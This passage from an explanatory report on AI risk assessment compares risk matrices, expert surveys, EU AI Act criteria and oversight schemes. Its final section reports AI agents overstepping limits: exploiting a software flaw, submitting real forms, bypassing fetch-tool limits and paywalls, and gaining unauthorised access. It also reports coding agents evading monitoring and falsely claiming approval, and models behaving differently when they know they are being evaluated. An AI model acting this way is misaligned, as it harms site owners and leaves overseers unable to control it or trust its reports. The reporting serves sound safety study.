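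The logarithmic grid in the previous section has the weakness that this experiment exposed, because nothing about a rating of 6 suggests that it is 100,000 times a rating of 1. Its designer could print the number of victims on the severity axis (10, 100 and so on up to a million) and the yearly frequency on the other. Readers would then have to multiply instead of adding, but they would see the quantities they were multiplying. This works only if someone has estimated those quantities. The impact scale in the British register is ordinal, so a label of 625 there would imply a ratio that nobody had measured, and Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such labels could make a rough assessment look precise.

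Participants also chose whether a city should spend its money on reducing a flood's likelihood or its impact by one level. They slightly preferred reducing impact, choosing it about 55% of the time (an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1, always likelihood, to 1, always impact). If every step is a factor of five, both options reduce expected harm equally, so this preference isn't a mistake. The shape of the matrix didn't affect the preference.

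Colour does seem to affect choices. In later studies the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran these experiments, found that people favoured moving a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people did so most. Preventing one injury would turn A green on the five-by-five grid, so a manager might pay more to prevent that injury than to prevent the next four. The centre advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

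These participants were members of the public, and most had no experience with matrices. Those with experience did comparatively well with the standard design, so professional risk managers may make fewer of these errors.

### Asking for a distribution

An assessor who has to mark one cell must decide which outcome to rate. Two experts with identical beliefs about D can mark opposite ends of the severity scale if one rates a typical year, in which nothing happens, and the other rates the disaster. Asking each expert to spread probability over all the severity levels avoids this.

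Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did so with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated severity only for those they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each one they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The levels covered ten types of harm, including these two:

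| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Below $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

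The experts did this twice, once for a "business as usual" scenario and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. In the first scenario, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
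| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The averages are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe differ. The gap between weapons and competitive dynamics could be noise, since their 95% confidence intervals (15.1–27.5% and 12.0–21.6%) overlap a good deal. But ratings with the same mean can differ much more than this. If an expert divides the points equally between levels 3 and 4, the mean is 3.5 and the chance of catastrophe is zero. If the expert divides them equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is still 3.5 but the chance of catastrophe is 25%.

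The mean also treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. Moving ten points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by 0.1, as does moving ten points from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the first change involves injuries and the second may involve millions of deaths.

Keeping the distribution also makes the two scenarios easier to compare. Mitigation lowered every risk's mean by roughly the same amount, between 0.36 and 0.53. But it cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, to 7%, while the chance from weapons and cyberattacks only fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so some of these differences may come from experts imagining different policies.

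### What a distribution leaves unsolved

A distribution over badly chosen levels still has the faults of those levels. The top level, "catastrophic", has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills just over a million people gets the same rating as human extinction, which is an extreme case of range compression. There is also a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot study, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they did not change the "severe" level. A $50 billion loss, like that from the Macondo blowout, therefore fits no level.

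Saeri and colleagues warn that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. The top level includes both a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in", which they suggest might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. It also starts at a loss of $100 billion, which would equate a death with $100,000. An expert could therefore arrive at a 21% chance of "catastrophic harm" by thinking mainly about money, so the figure is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. Partly for this reason, forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

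Averaging the panel's ratings also hides disagreement. A mean of 20% can mean that everyone said 20%, or that a fifth said 80% and the rest said 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They also note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

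The number of levels on the form can also affect the answers. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* describes a bias towards giving every category equal probability, as if people started from equal shares and adjusted too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of related experiments, mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker. With five levels, equal shares would give catastrophe 20%. If the designers had split the top level in two at 100 million deaths, equal shares would give a third of the probability to outcomes with more than a million deaths. The AI experts did more than split their points evenly, which would have produced a mean of 3.0. But the bias could have inflated the figures for risks they considered remote, and no risk in the survey got less than 5%, even with mitigation.

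Such inflation can be large for D, whose chance of happening within five years is about 0.005%. An expert who works in whole percentage points has to enter either 0, which treats D as impossible, or 1, which is 200 times too high. A, B and C, by contrast, all get the same distribution, with nearly all the points on "substantial", because each would seriously harm about 50 people in five years.

### Concern and vulnerability

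Saeri and colleagues also let all 272 experts pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by severity. The gap may be partly because the two groups of raters were different, since people could pick risks outside their own field, and because a risk in the news comes to mind more easily. It may also be because none of the ten types of harm covers emotional dependence or weaker social ties, which are both part of overreliance. This would matter for C, where a public assistant could do a lot of damage that no column records. The survey had the same difficulty with the welfare of AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the low severity ratings there don't mean the experts judged the issue unimportant.

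In separate questions, experts rated how vulnerable different groups are on a scale from 1 to 5, where being vulnerable means being both exposed to a risk and sensitive to it. AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people affected by AI decisions, whether or not they use AI) had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and companies that provide computing infrastructure or data mostly got 2. But the experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 sectors of the economy, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. Health care got a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

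The experts agreed much more about extreme vulnerability than about the middle of the scale. Their ratings met the study's test for consensus in 81% of the cases with a median of 5, but in only 14% of those with a median of 3. The finding about users and the public is therefore fairly solid as a statement of expert opinion, but it is less useful for comparing risks because the ratings are close to saturation, where nearly everything gets a top rating. The categories are also very broad. The patients in A and B and the victims of D all count as affected stakeholders, although a patient in B faces at least 200 times the individual risk of a potential victim of D.

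## Representing where and for what a system is used

A broad label such as "health care" can't separate two uses of AI that both take place in hospitals and affect patients. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give a clearer example from the armed forces, comparing a system that only scans and transliterates archival documents with one that is part of a targeting system. Both are "military", but a mistake in the archival work spoils a transcript, while a mistake in targeting can kill people. They therefore describe a deployment context by its use case and its environment.

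An assessor also needs to know who uses the system, which other systems it can reach and what is at stake if it goes wrong. For the imaginary model, the record might look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose medication orders | Place medication orders | Answer whatever people ask |
| Setting | Hospital ward | Hospital ward | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Users | Clinicians | Hospital staff who set it up | 20 million members of the public |
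| Connected systems | Patient records, read only | Patient records and the ordering system | Web search |
| Stakes | Injury or death from a wrong drug or dose | The same | Anything from bad advice to a mass disaster |

D has no column because nobody deploys an assistant to cause a disaster. It arises from the same deployment as C, and an assessor who records only the intended task will miss it.

### An operating envelope for each use

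Engineers of self-driving cars already specify the conditions a car can handle, called its operational design domain, because a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. Khlaaf proposes doing the same for AI systems in general. Most audits of algorithms test general properties without specifying where the system will operate. This makes evaluating a general-purpose model intractable, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks.

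In Khlaaf's procedure, the assessor first picks one application and a level of detail, such as the product specification, the software architecture or day-to-day operation. A model with several intended applications needs a separate assessment for each. The assessor then describes the use in five categories:

- **Application:** the field in which the system works. Khlaaf lists 17 examples, from human health to journalism and defence.
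- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including the people the model makes judgements about, the people whose data trained it and the workers who labelled that data. If there is a human in the loop, the assessor also records what that person is for. The nine options include correcting errors, carrying accountability and adding friction.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code, the user interface or maintenance.
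- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, race, migration status and others.
- **Assets:** what the organisation has to protect, such as data, computing power, money and staff.

Next, the assessor goes through the categories, including those that don't look risky, and asks what hazards could arise from their interaction. Each hazard gets a row in a table. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is that more cancers go undetected. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car produces a value that is not a number. The value reaches the module that handles the speed limit, and the car accelerates out of control.

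Finally, the assessor rates each hazard's severity from 1 to 4 and its frequency from A to E, then looks up the pair in a 20-cell table. The skin cancer hazard gets 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor proposes ways to reduce the risk, rates it again, and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

The five categories would help a hospital notice that A has a clinician in the loop and B doesn't. None of them covers the number of people exposed, so they don't record that A has ten times as many patients, though Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories. Taking one entry from each of the sample lists, and counting only the main kinds of vector, gives roughly 13,000 combinations for a single application. No assessor will consider them all, so finding the important hazards still depends on experience, and the lists serve mainly as a reminder.

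The last step has the same problems as the risk matrix. The top severity category begins at a single death, so a wrong dose that kills one patient and D, with its million victims, both get a 1. Frequency is even harder to rate, and Khlaaf says that estimating likelihood is beyond the scope of the paper. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component fails at random, but software fails systematically, whenever the conditions that expose a flaw occur. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because the design determines how a model learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf's framework therefore improves the choice of what to rate, but the assessor still needs another source for the frequencies.

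Khlaaf defends assessing one use at a time by comparing it to aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Requiring evaluation of a general-purpose model on every conceivable task first would go against established safety practice and achieve little. The comparison is a good reason to start with known uses, but it gives less assurance that the results will hold, because anyone can put a model to a new use by typing a different request, which isn't possible with a certified airliner.

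### A legal list of uses

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk by one of two routes, so not every provider has to work out the risk of a use from scratch. The first route is for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The second is a list of uses, Annex III, in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include a risk management system, and most other systems face few obligations or none.

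The European Commission can extend the list. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page sets two conditions: the new use must fall within one of the existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the systems already on the list. For the second condition, the Commission has to take eleven criteria into account. A and B would probably count as medical devices and so become high-risk by the first route, but they make a convenient test of the criteria:

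| Criterion in Article 7(2) | A compared with B |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | A advises, B acts |
| Extent of use | A is worse, with ten times as many patients |
| Nature and amount of data | Same kind of health data, but more of it in A |
| Autonomy, and whether a person can override the system | B is worse |
| Harm already caused, or documented concerns | Equal, at ten people a year |
| Potential extent of harm, including how many people or which groups it affects | A reaches more people |
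| Dependence on the outcome, for example because people can't opt out | Equal |
| Imbalance of power, or vulnerability of those affected | Equal |
| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Equal |
| Size and likelihood of the benefits | Debatable |
| Protection and redress under existing EU law | Equal |

The criteria cover much that a matrix leaves out, including who is vulnerable and how autonomously the system acts. But A is worse on some criteria and B on others, and Article 7 sets no weights and no rule for combining them, so two officials could apply it conscientiously and rank the systems differently. Only the reversibility criterion comes with a fixed answer, since the Commission may not treat outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Article 7 also requires a comparison with the uses already listed, which surely differ in risk,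 but it doesn't specify whether a new use has to match the least risky, the most risky or something in between.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) confirm in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk. They read the Act as weighing harms against a system's purpose, and then weighing the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans AI that infers emotions in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons. On this reading, exact weights might be inappropriate, since there is no agreed way to measure a right such as non-discrimination against a commercial benefit. Without exact weights, though, a company would struggle to predict the result.

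Companies also have some influence over how a system is classified. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk in its specific application and so escape the high-risk class. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers can also choose how to calculate risk, since they have an incentive to choose a method that gives a low result. The provider also defines the intended purpose through the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also relies on the provider's intention. It explains that an AI component in a regulated product has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience or automation.

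The same amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. The criteria in Article 7 show which attributes lawmakers considered relevant, but there is no record yet of how well the criteria work.

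### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object to assigning risk categories by area of use. They argue that the areas in a draft of the Act are too broad, so the rules can be too strict for one application and too lax for another in the same area. They would let the same system fall into different risk categories under different conditions.

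The method comes from climate science. The IPCC divides the risk of a disaster such as a flood into three determinants: the hazard, the exposure (the people and things within its reach) and the vulnerability (whatever makes them likely to suffer). Later researchers added a fourth, the response, which covers existing measures that reduce the risk. Guide 51 treats exposure as one part of the probability of harm, but in climate science it is closer to an inventory of what the hazard could reach.

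This scheme describes the difference between A and B well:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model produces a wrong order | The same |
| Exposure | 50,000 patients a year | 5,000 patients a year |
| Vulnerability | Patients who are already ill | The same |
| Response | A clinician stops about nine harmful orders in ten | Nobody approves the order |

A manager who wants to know what could go wrong next year can look at the clinicians in A and the number of patients in B.

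Novelli and colleagues also examine the factors behind each determinant, which they call drivers, and distinguish three ways in which these interact. Independent drivers can add to the overall risk, as when a system has both biased data and a coding mistake. Drivers can compound, so that the combination has an effect of its own, as when training data that represents a group poorly does more damage because the model also fits its data too closely. One driver can also set off others in a cascade, as when an opaque model becomes unpredictable and then hard to manage. Deciding which of these applies takes judgement, but a form that only asks for a separate rating of each driver cannot record compounding or cascades.

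In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Ferrigno, Rotolo, Novelli and colleagues suggest how to combine the four determinants. Hazard and response together determine the likelihood of harm, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine its severity. Likelihood and severity are also the two axes of the matrix, but with this method an assessor can explain how each rating came about. The assessor then weighs the risk against the application's benefits.

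One method for assessing effects on fundamental rights divides a system's use into deployment scenarios. One example is an AI system that helps a university allocate scholarships. If the students consent and the system stores little data, it promotes privacy. If it uses family income without asking for consent, it demotes privacy and promotes social assistance. If it uses academic performance, it promotes merit instead. The task and the institution are the same in all three scenarios, so a description of use has to include more than those two facts.

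For each scenario, the assessor ranks the rights involved in order of priority and decides which ones it upholds and which it demotes. A right in position $x$ on a list of $y$ rights counts for $y/x$, and the score is

$$\text{Degree} = \sum_{\text{upheld}} \frac{y}{x} - \sum_{\text{demoted}} \frac{y}{x},$$

added up over all scenarios. Higher is better, and Ferrigno and colleagues call the legal risk minimal when the developer designs the system for the selection of scenarios with the highest score. For a general-purpose model, they add the scores of all its domains.

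The formula can approve uses that many people would reject. Suppose a scenario involves four rights and demotes the most important one, such as the right to life, but upholds the other three. It loses 4 and gains 4/2 + 4/3 + 4/4 ≈ 4.33, so its score is slightly above zero and the best selection includes it. The weights treat ranks as amounts, and the formula leaves out probabilities and the number of people affected. An assessor can also count a harmless use twice by dividing it into two scenarios. The chapter presents the formula as a heuristic and leaves a complete formal model to future work, so these are problems to fix in the next version. The chapter's account of scenarios doesn't depend on the formula.

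### Asking first whether the context is high-stakes

Stix and colleagues use context differently, because they want an approach that policymakers can apply without first estimating the risk. They study loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make this possible and at what level they become dangerous, so the report concentrates on factors outside the model that people can decide.

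The first decision is whether the deployment context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could reasonably be expected to have severe effects and that features such as complexity or a short time to respond make it likely to spread. Policymakers might include three suggested environments: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The evidence behind this list is thin. The supporting review of 40 published scenarios for loss of control found only 12 that were concrete, of which two concerned infrastructure and two the military. AI research was added because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it.

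The classification then guides what the system may do. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, from permissions, the actions it is authorized to take with them. A system might have access to a social media site but lack permission to publish there. They recommend granting only the affordances and permissions the task requires in any context, and checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They recommend against deployment in a few contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

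A yes-or-no question needs no probability, so it avoids the step that Khlaaf had to leave open, but it is crude. European cybersecurity rules count health as a critical sector, so A and B might both be high-stakes, and the difference between them would appear only later, in their permissions. C would probably not be high-stakes, so D would come from a product in the lower class. D involves misuse, which is outside the scope of a report about loss of control, but an organisation that used the question as its only screen would miss it.

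### A model that can do almost anything

All of these methods require someone to specify the system's use. A general-purpose model has unlimited possible uses, which leaves an assessor with roughly three options.

The first approach is to assess each use separately, as Khlaaf recommends and as the chipmaker NVIDIA does with its ratings of use cases. This gives the most useful detail and lets the hospital treat A and B differently. It misses the uses that nobody thought of, which for a public assistant may be most of them. Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "other" scenarios would at least show that the list is incomplete. Separate assessments also don't show what the uses have in common. A, B and C run on the same model, so one faulty update could make all three worse at once.

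The second option is to rate the model by its worst use. This keeps a dangerous use from being hidden among hundreds of harmless ones, as it could be in a sum like that of Ferrigno and colleagues. But someone has to decide how to measure "worst". D is the worst use by number of victims in a single event, and B is the worst by individual risk. Every product built on the model also gets the same rating, including a tool that only sorts a hospital's old letters. Adding a clinician to B doesn't improve the hospital's rating, because the worst use remains as bad as before. If most capable models have at least one catastrophic use, they will also all get the highest risk rating, and the ratings won't distinguish between them.

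The third option is to use software to enforce the described operating conditions. B becomes A if it loses permission to write to the ordering system and its orders go to a clinician instead. This works best where the dangerous step is a distinct action, such as sending an order or a payment. It works less well for a system that mostly produces text, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. Tight limits also make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them. They also note that advanced systems might persuade people to grant more access, or find a way around the limits.

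European law has begun to require such restrictions for one kind of harm. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to generate this material. It also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, and expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by leaving the misuse out of the instructions. This is closer to what D requires than the intended purpose in Article 7, but it only works for harms that lawmakers have named in advance.

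### Use that changes after release

An assessment can also become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's 20 million users, or 200,000 people, begin to ask it how much of their medicine to take. Even if each of them runs only a fiftieth of the risk of a patient in B, or 1 in 25,000 a year, about eight more people a year suffer serious harm, and C's expected harm rises from 10 to about 18. The assistant's documented application, setting and intended purpose are still the same as at release.

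Two of the criteria in Article 7 could reveal such a change, because they cover the extent to which people use a system and the harm it has already caused. But the Commission applies them to whole categories of use when it revises the list, and reports of harm arrive only after people have been hurt. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. The second kind of reassessment requires someone to notice the change. A hospital can notice changes by comparing the orders that its system handles with the wards and drugs in the original assessment. The assistant's developer would have to sample conversations and sort them by topic, and a developer who has released the model for download doesn't see the conversations.

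## Representing how far a system acts on its own

Clinicians can also become less careful after the model's release, which raises the risk of A even if the model, the ward and the patients stay the same. How much it rises depends on what determines the chances of harm in A and B.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that the model produces a dangerous order for 1% of patients. The ordering system has automatic checks, such as a maximum dose for each drug, which stop 80% of the dangerous orders and miss 20%. In B nobody looks at what is left, so 0.2% of patients, or 1 in 500, suffer serious harm. In A a clinician reads every order that passes the checks and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, which brings the chance down to 1 in 5,000. In general,

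$$h = e \times m \times (1 - c)$$

where $h$ is a patient's chance of serious harm, $e$ is the rate of dangerous orders, $m$ is the share that the automatic checks miss, and $c$ is the share of the remainder that a person catches. B is the case where $c$ is zero. For the 50,000 patients in A, different catch rates have these results:

| Catch rate | Chance of serious harm | People harmed per year |
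|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,500 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 0% | 1 in 500 | 100 |

If the share of errors that clinicians catch drops from 90% to 80%, the harm doubles because they miss twice as many. A drop from 10% to zero would raise the harm by only a ninth.

These catch rates are invented, but a real one might fall because only about 1 in 500 of the orders that reach a clinician is dangerous, so approving without much thought is nearly always harmless. A better model can make clinicians even less careful by making dangerous orders rarer. If they became five times rarer, a clinician would see one in about 2,500, and if the catch rate then fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of harm would be 1% ÷ 5 × 20% × 50%, or 1 in 5,000, the same as before the model improved.

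The number of people harmed depends on how many errors clinicians catch among those that get past the software, and even attentive clinicians may catch fewer of these than their overall miss rate suggests. In A, the automatic checks stop 400 of the 500 dangerous orders a year. Suppose that clinicians working without the checks would miss 50 of the 500, or 10%. If they also missed 10% of the 100 orders that get past the checks, 10 people would suffer harm. But if all 50 are among those 100, perhaps because the errors are hard to see in the patient's record, 50 people would.

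Autonomy therefore multiplies the harm from errors that nothing else has caught. Removing the clinician from A makes it ten times as dangerous, while removing the human from a tool that sorts old letters changes almost nothing, because there was hardly any serious harm to multiply. A method that adds points for autonomy scores both changes the same, which is a problem for some of the composite scores discussed later.

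A hospital can measure the catch rate by planting dangerous orders for fictitious patients and counting how many the clinicians stop. If they stop 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, which would mean A harms between 6 and 17 people a year. The hospital would have to repeat the test, because the clinicians' habits take time to form.

### Rigour and controllability

In safety engineering, a safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the share of cases in which it fails when needed. For the clinicians in A, it is 10%. Khlaaf explains that engineers decide how much risk is tolerable and then give each safeguard a target, called a safety integrity level, that limits this probability. Software doesn't fail at random as hardware parts do, so its developers use more rigorous methods for more demanding targets, without claiming to have measured a failure rate. Khlaaf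 recommends basing AI risk assessments on MIL-STD-882E, a later edition of the US military safety standard in the fuel leak example, because it covers whole systems, not just their parts.

An assessor can let the required rigour depend on how much the software does without a person. An invented table could look like this:

| What the software does | Could cause minor injuries | Could kill |
|---|---|---|
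| Acts before anyone can stop it | Moderate rigour | Highest rigour |
| Acts after a person approves | Basic rigour | High rigour |
| Only informs a person | Basic rigour | Moderate rigour |

B needs the highest rigour and A needs high rigour. The assessor doesn't have to estimate probabilities, which is useful when nobody has data. But A stays in the same cell whether its clinicians catch 90% or 50% of dangerous orders, and C gets only "moderate" despite its 20 million users.

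For AI, "rigour" also has to mean something developers can do. Khlaaf points out that many techniques for building confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to machine-learned models in an equivalent form. The hospital could still apply them to the ordinary software around the model. If better automatic checks missed 2% of dangerous orders instead of 20%, B's chance of harm would be 1 in 5,000, the same as A's, with no clinician involved.

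Carmakers account for the human differently. ISO 26262, the standard behind the procedure Krisper describes, combines severity, exposure and how well the driver could control the situation. For example, a faint brake fault and a locked steering wheel might have the same severity and exposure. On a controllability scale from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (nearly impossible), the brake fault might get a 1 and the steering fault a 3 when there is a driver, so their totals differ by two points. Without a driver, both get a 3 and the totals are equal.

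The worst controllability rating is correct in each case, but if every car gets it, it adds the same amount to every total and no longer helps distinguish the cars. The same would happen in a hospital where every system places its own drug orders. An assessor would then need an attribute that still varies, such as the time between the order and the dose. If a pharmacist prepares the drug an hour after the order, the pharmacist has a chance to notice a mistake, but there is no time to catch one if a pump starts immediately.

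### Levels named after the user's role

Scales of automation date back to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions), based on what is left for the user to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts these levels and assigns each one a risk tier. The hospital examples below are invented.

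| Level | User's role | Example in a hospital | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs every action | A clinician dictates an order and the system enters it | Low |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the agent | Both edit the same treatment plan | Low |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice when the agent asks | The system draws up the plan and asks about the patient's preferences | Medium |
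| 4 | Approver: gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations | The system places routine orders and asks about opioids | Medium |
| 5 | Observer: can only monitor | B | High |

B clearly belongs on level 5. A is harder to place because the levels combine who plans with who has to agree, and in A those are different parties. The model takes the lead, as on level 3, but the clinician approves every order, which is stricter than level 4. Either way, A gets a medium rating.

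Which orders need approval can matter more than the level. Suppose the hospital moves A to a true level 4, where the system passes only a tenth of its orders to a clinician. Suppose also that this tenth contains 80 of the 100 dangerous orders that get past the automatic checks each year. A clinician who catches 90% of those stops 72, so 28 people a year suffer harm. That is nearly three times as many as before the move, but fewer than the 50 who would suffer harm if clinicians read every order inattentively. If the system chose the tenth at random, 91 people would suffer harm. All these arrangements are rated medium on the scale.

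The levels are still useful as a description, because "approver" describes what a hospital's staff must do more precisely than "human in the loop" does. Khlaaf warns that companies can include a person mainly to shift accountability away from themselves, which does not increase the share of errors caught.

### Influence and consequence

Medical assessors have a scheme for rating a system's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence, and how bad a wrong decision would be. The scheme doesn't depend on who formally makes the decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, adapt it from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. They argue that a system poses a risk only when someone uses it to settle a particular question.

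Influence and consequence are each rated low, medium or high, and the two ratings combine into a result of low, low-medium, medium, medium-high or high. A system rated low on both gets a low result, and each step up in either rating raises the result by one step.

The scheme can capture the drift in A that the autonomy levels don't capture. While clinicians compare each proposal with the patient's chart, the model's influence is arguably medium and A's overall rating is medium-high. Once they approve almost everything, both the model's influence and the overall rating are high, although the formal procedure hasn't changed. But someone has to notice the drift, and a drop from 90% to 80% might not change the category.

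The rating then determines the oversight. For high risks, Kandikatla and Radeljić require a "human in command", where a person keeps the authority to decide and the system only supports the decision. For medium to medium-high risks, a person must approve the output before it takes effect. For low to medium risks, the system may run on its own while someone monitors it. B would be rated high, so the hospital would have to turn it into something like A.

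It is less clear what the hospital should do if A itself is rated high, because A already has the prescribed oversight. The same difficulty arises in one of the worked examples, where a bank's model for approving loans has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer must make the final decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić do not rate the model again with the officer in place. If its influence is still high, the oversight has not lowered the rating. If its influence is now medium, the bank needs to know that the officer exercises independent judgement.

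Oversight can also count twice in this scheme. The consequence rating includes severity, probability and the chance of detecting an error before it causes harm. An attentive clinician improves that chance and also reduces the model's influence, so the rate at which the clinician catches errors affects both axes.

Kandikatla and Radeljić quote a more fundamental objection from Green, who argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies make faulty government algorithms look legitimate. Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be responsible for deciding whether to use an algorithm. The objection goes too far if it means that no reviewer ever helps, because that depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which can be measured for each task. But it is a good reason not to assume that reviewers catch most errors.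 Kandikatla and Radeljić also acknowledge that review causes delays in emergencies, yet they would have a person confirm or command a self-driving car's collision avoidance, and that person would often respond too late.

### Agents that go beyond their permissions

Autonomy levels and approval rules describe how a deployer sets a system up. They give the right answer only if the system stays within those limits. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of case in which its model Claude did something it should not have done:

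- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

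The link-shortening cases are the clearest evidence against inferring a system's autonomy from its settings, because Claude found a way around a limit on what the fetch tool could do. In the form cases, by contrast, the permission was broader than the task required. A system that can fill in forms can also submit the wrong one, so an assessor could have found the problem by listing what the system was able to do.

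The recorded settings can also be wrong from the start. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a July 2026 report by Axios, describes cybersecurity tests in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A form filled in before the tests would have wrongly recorded the environment as sealed.

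Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than those cybersecurity incidents and found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. A deployer can therefore still largely choose how autonomous a system is, but removing its connection limits it more reliably than giving it a rule about how to use that connection.

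The cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for it in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. Some agents merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

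Tests may also overstate how badly models behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. Anthropic's cases come from internal use as well as evaluations, so this gap can't account for all of them.

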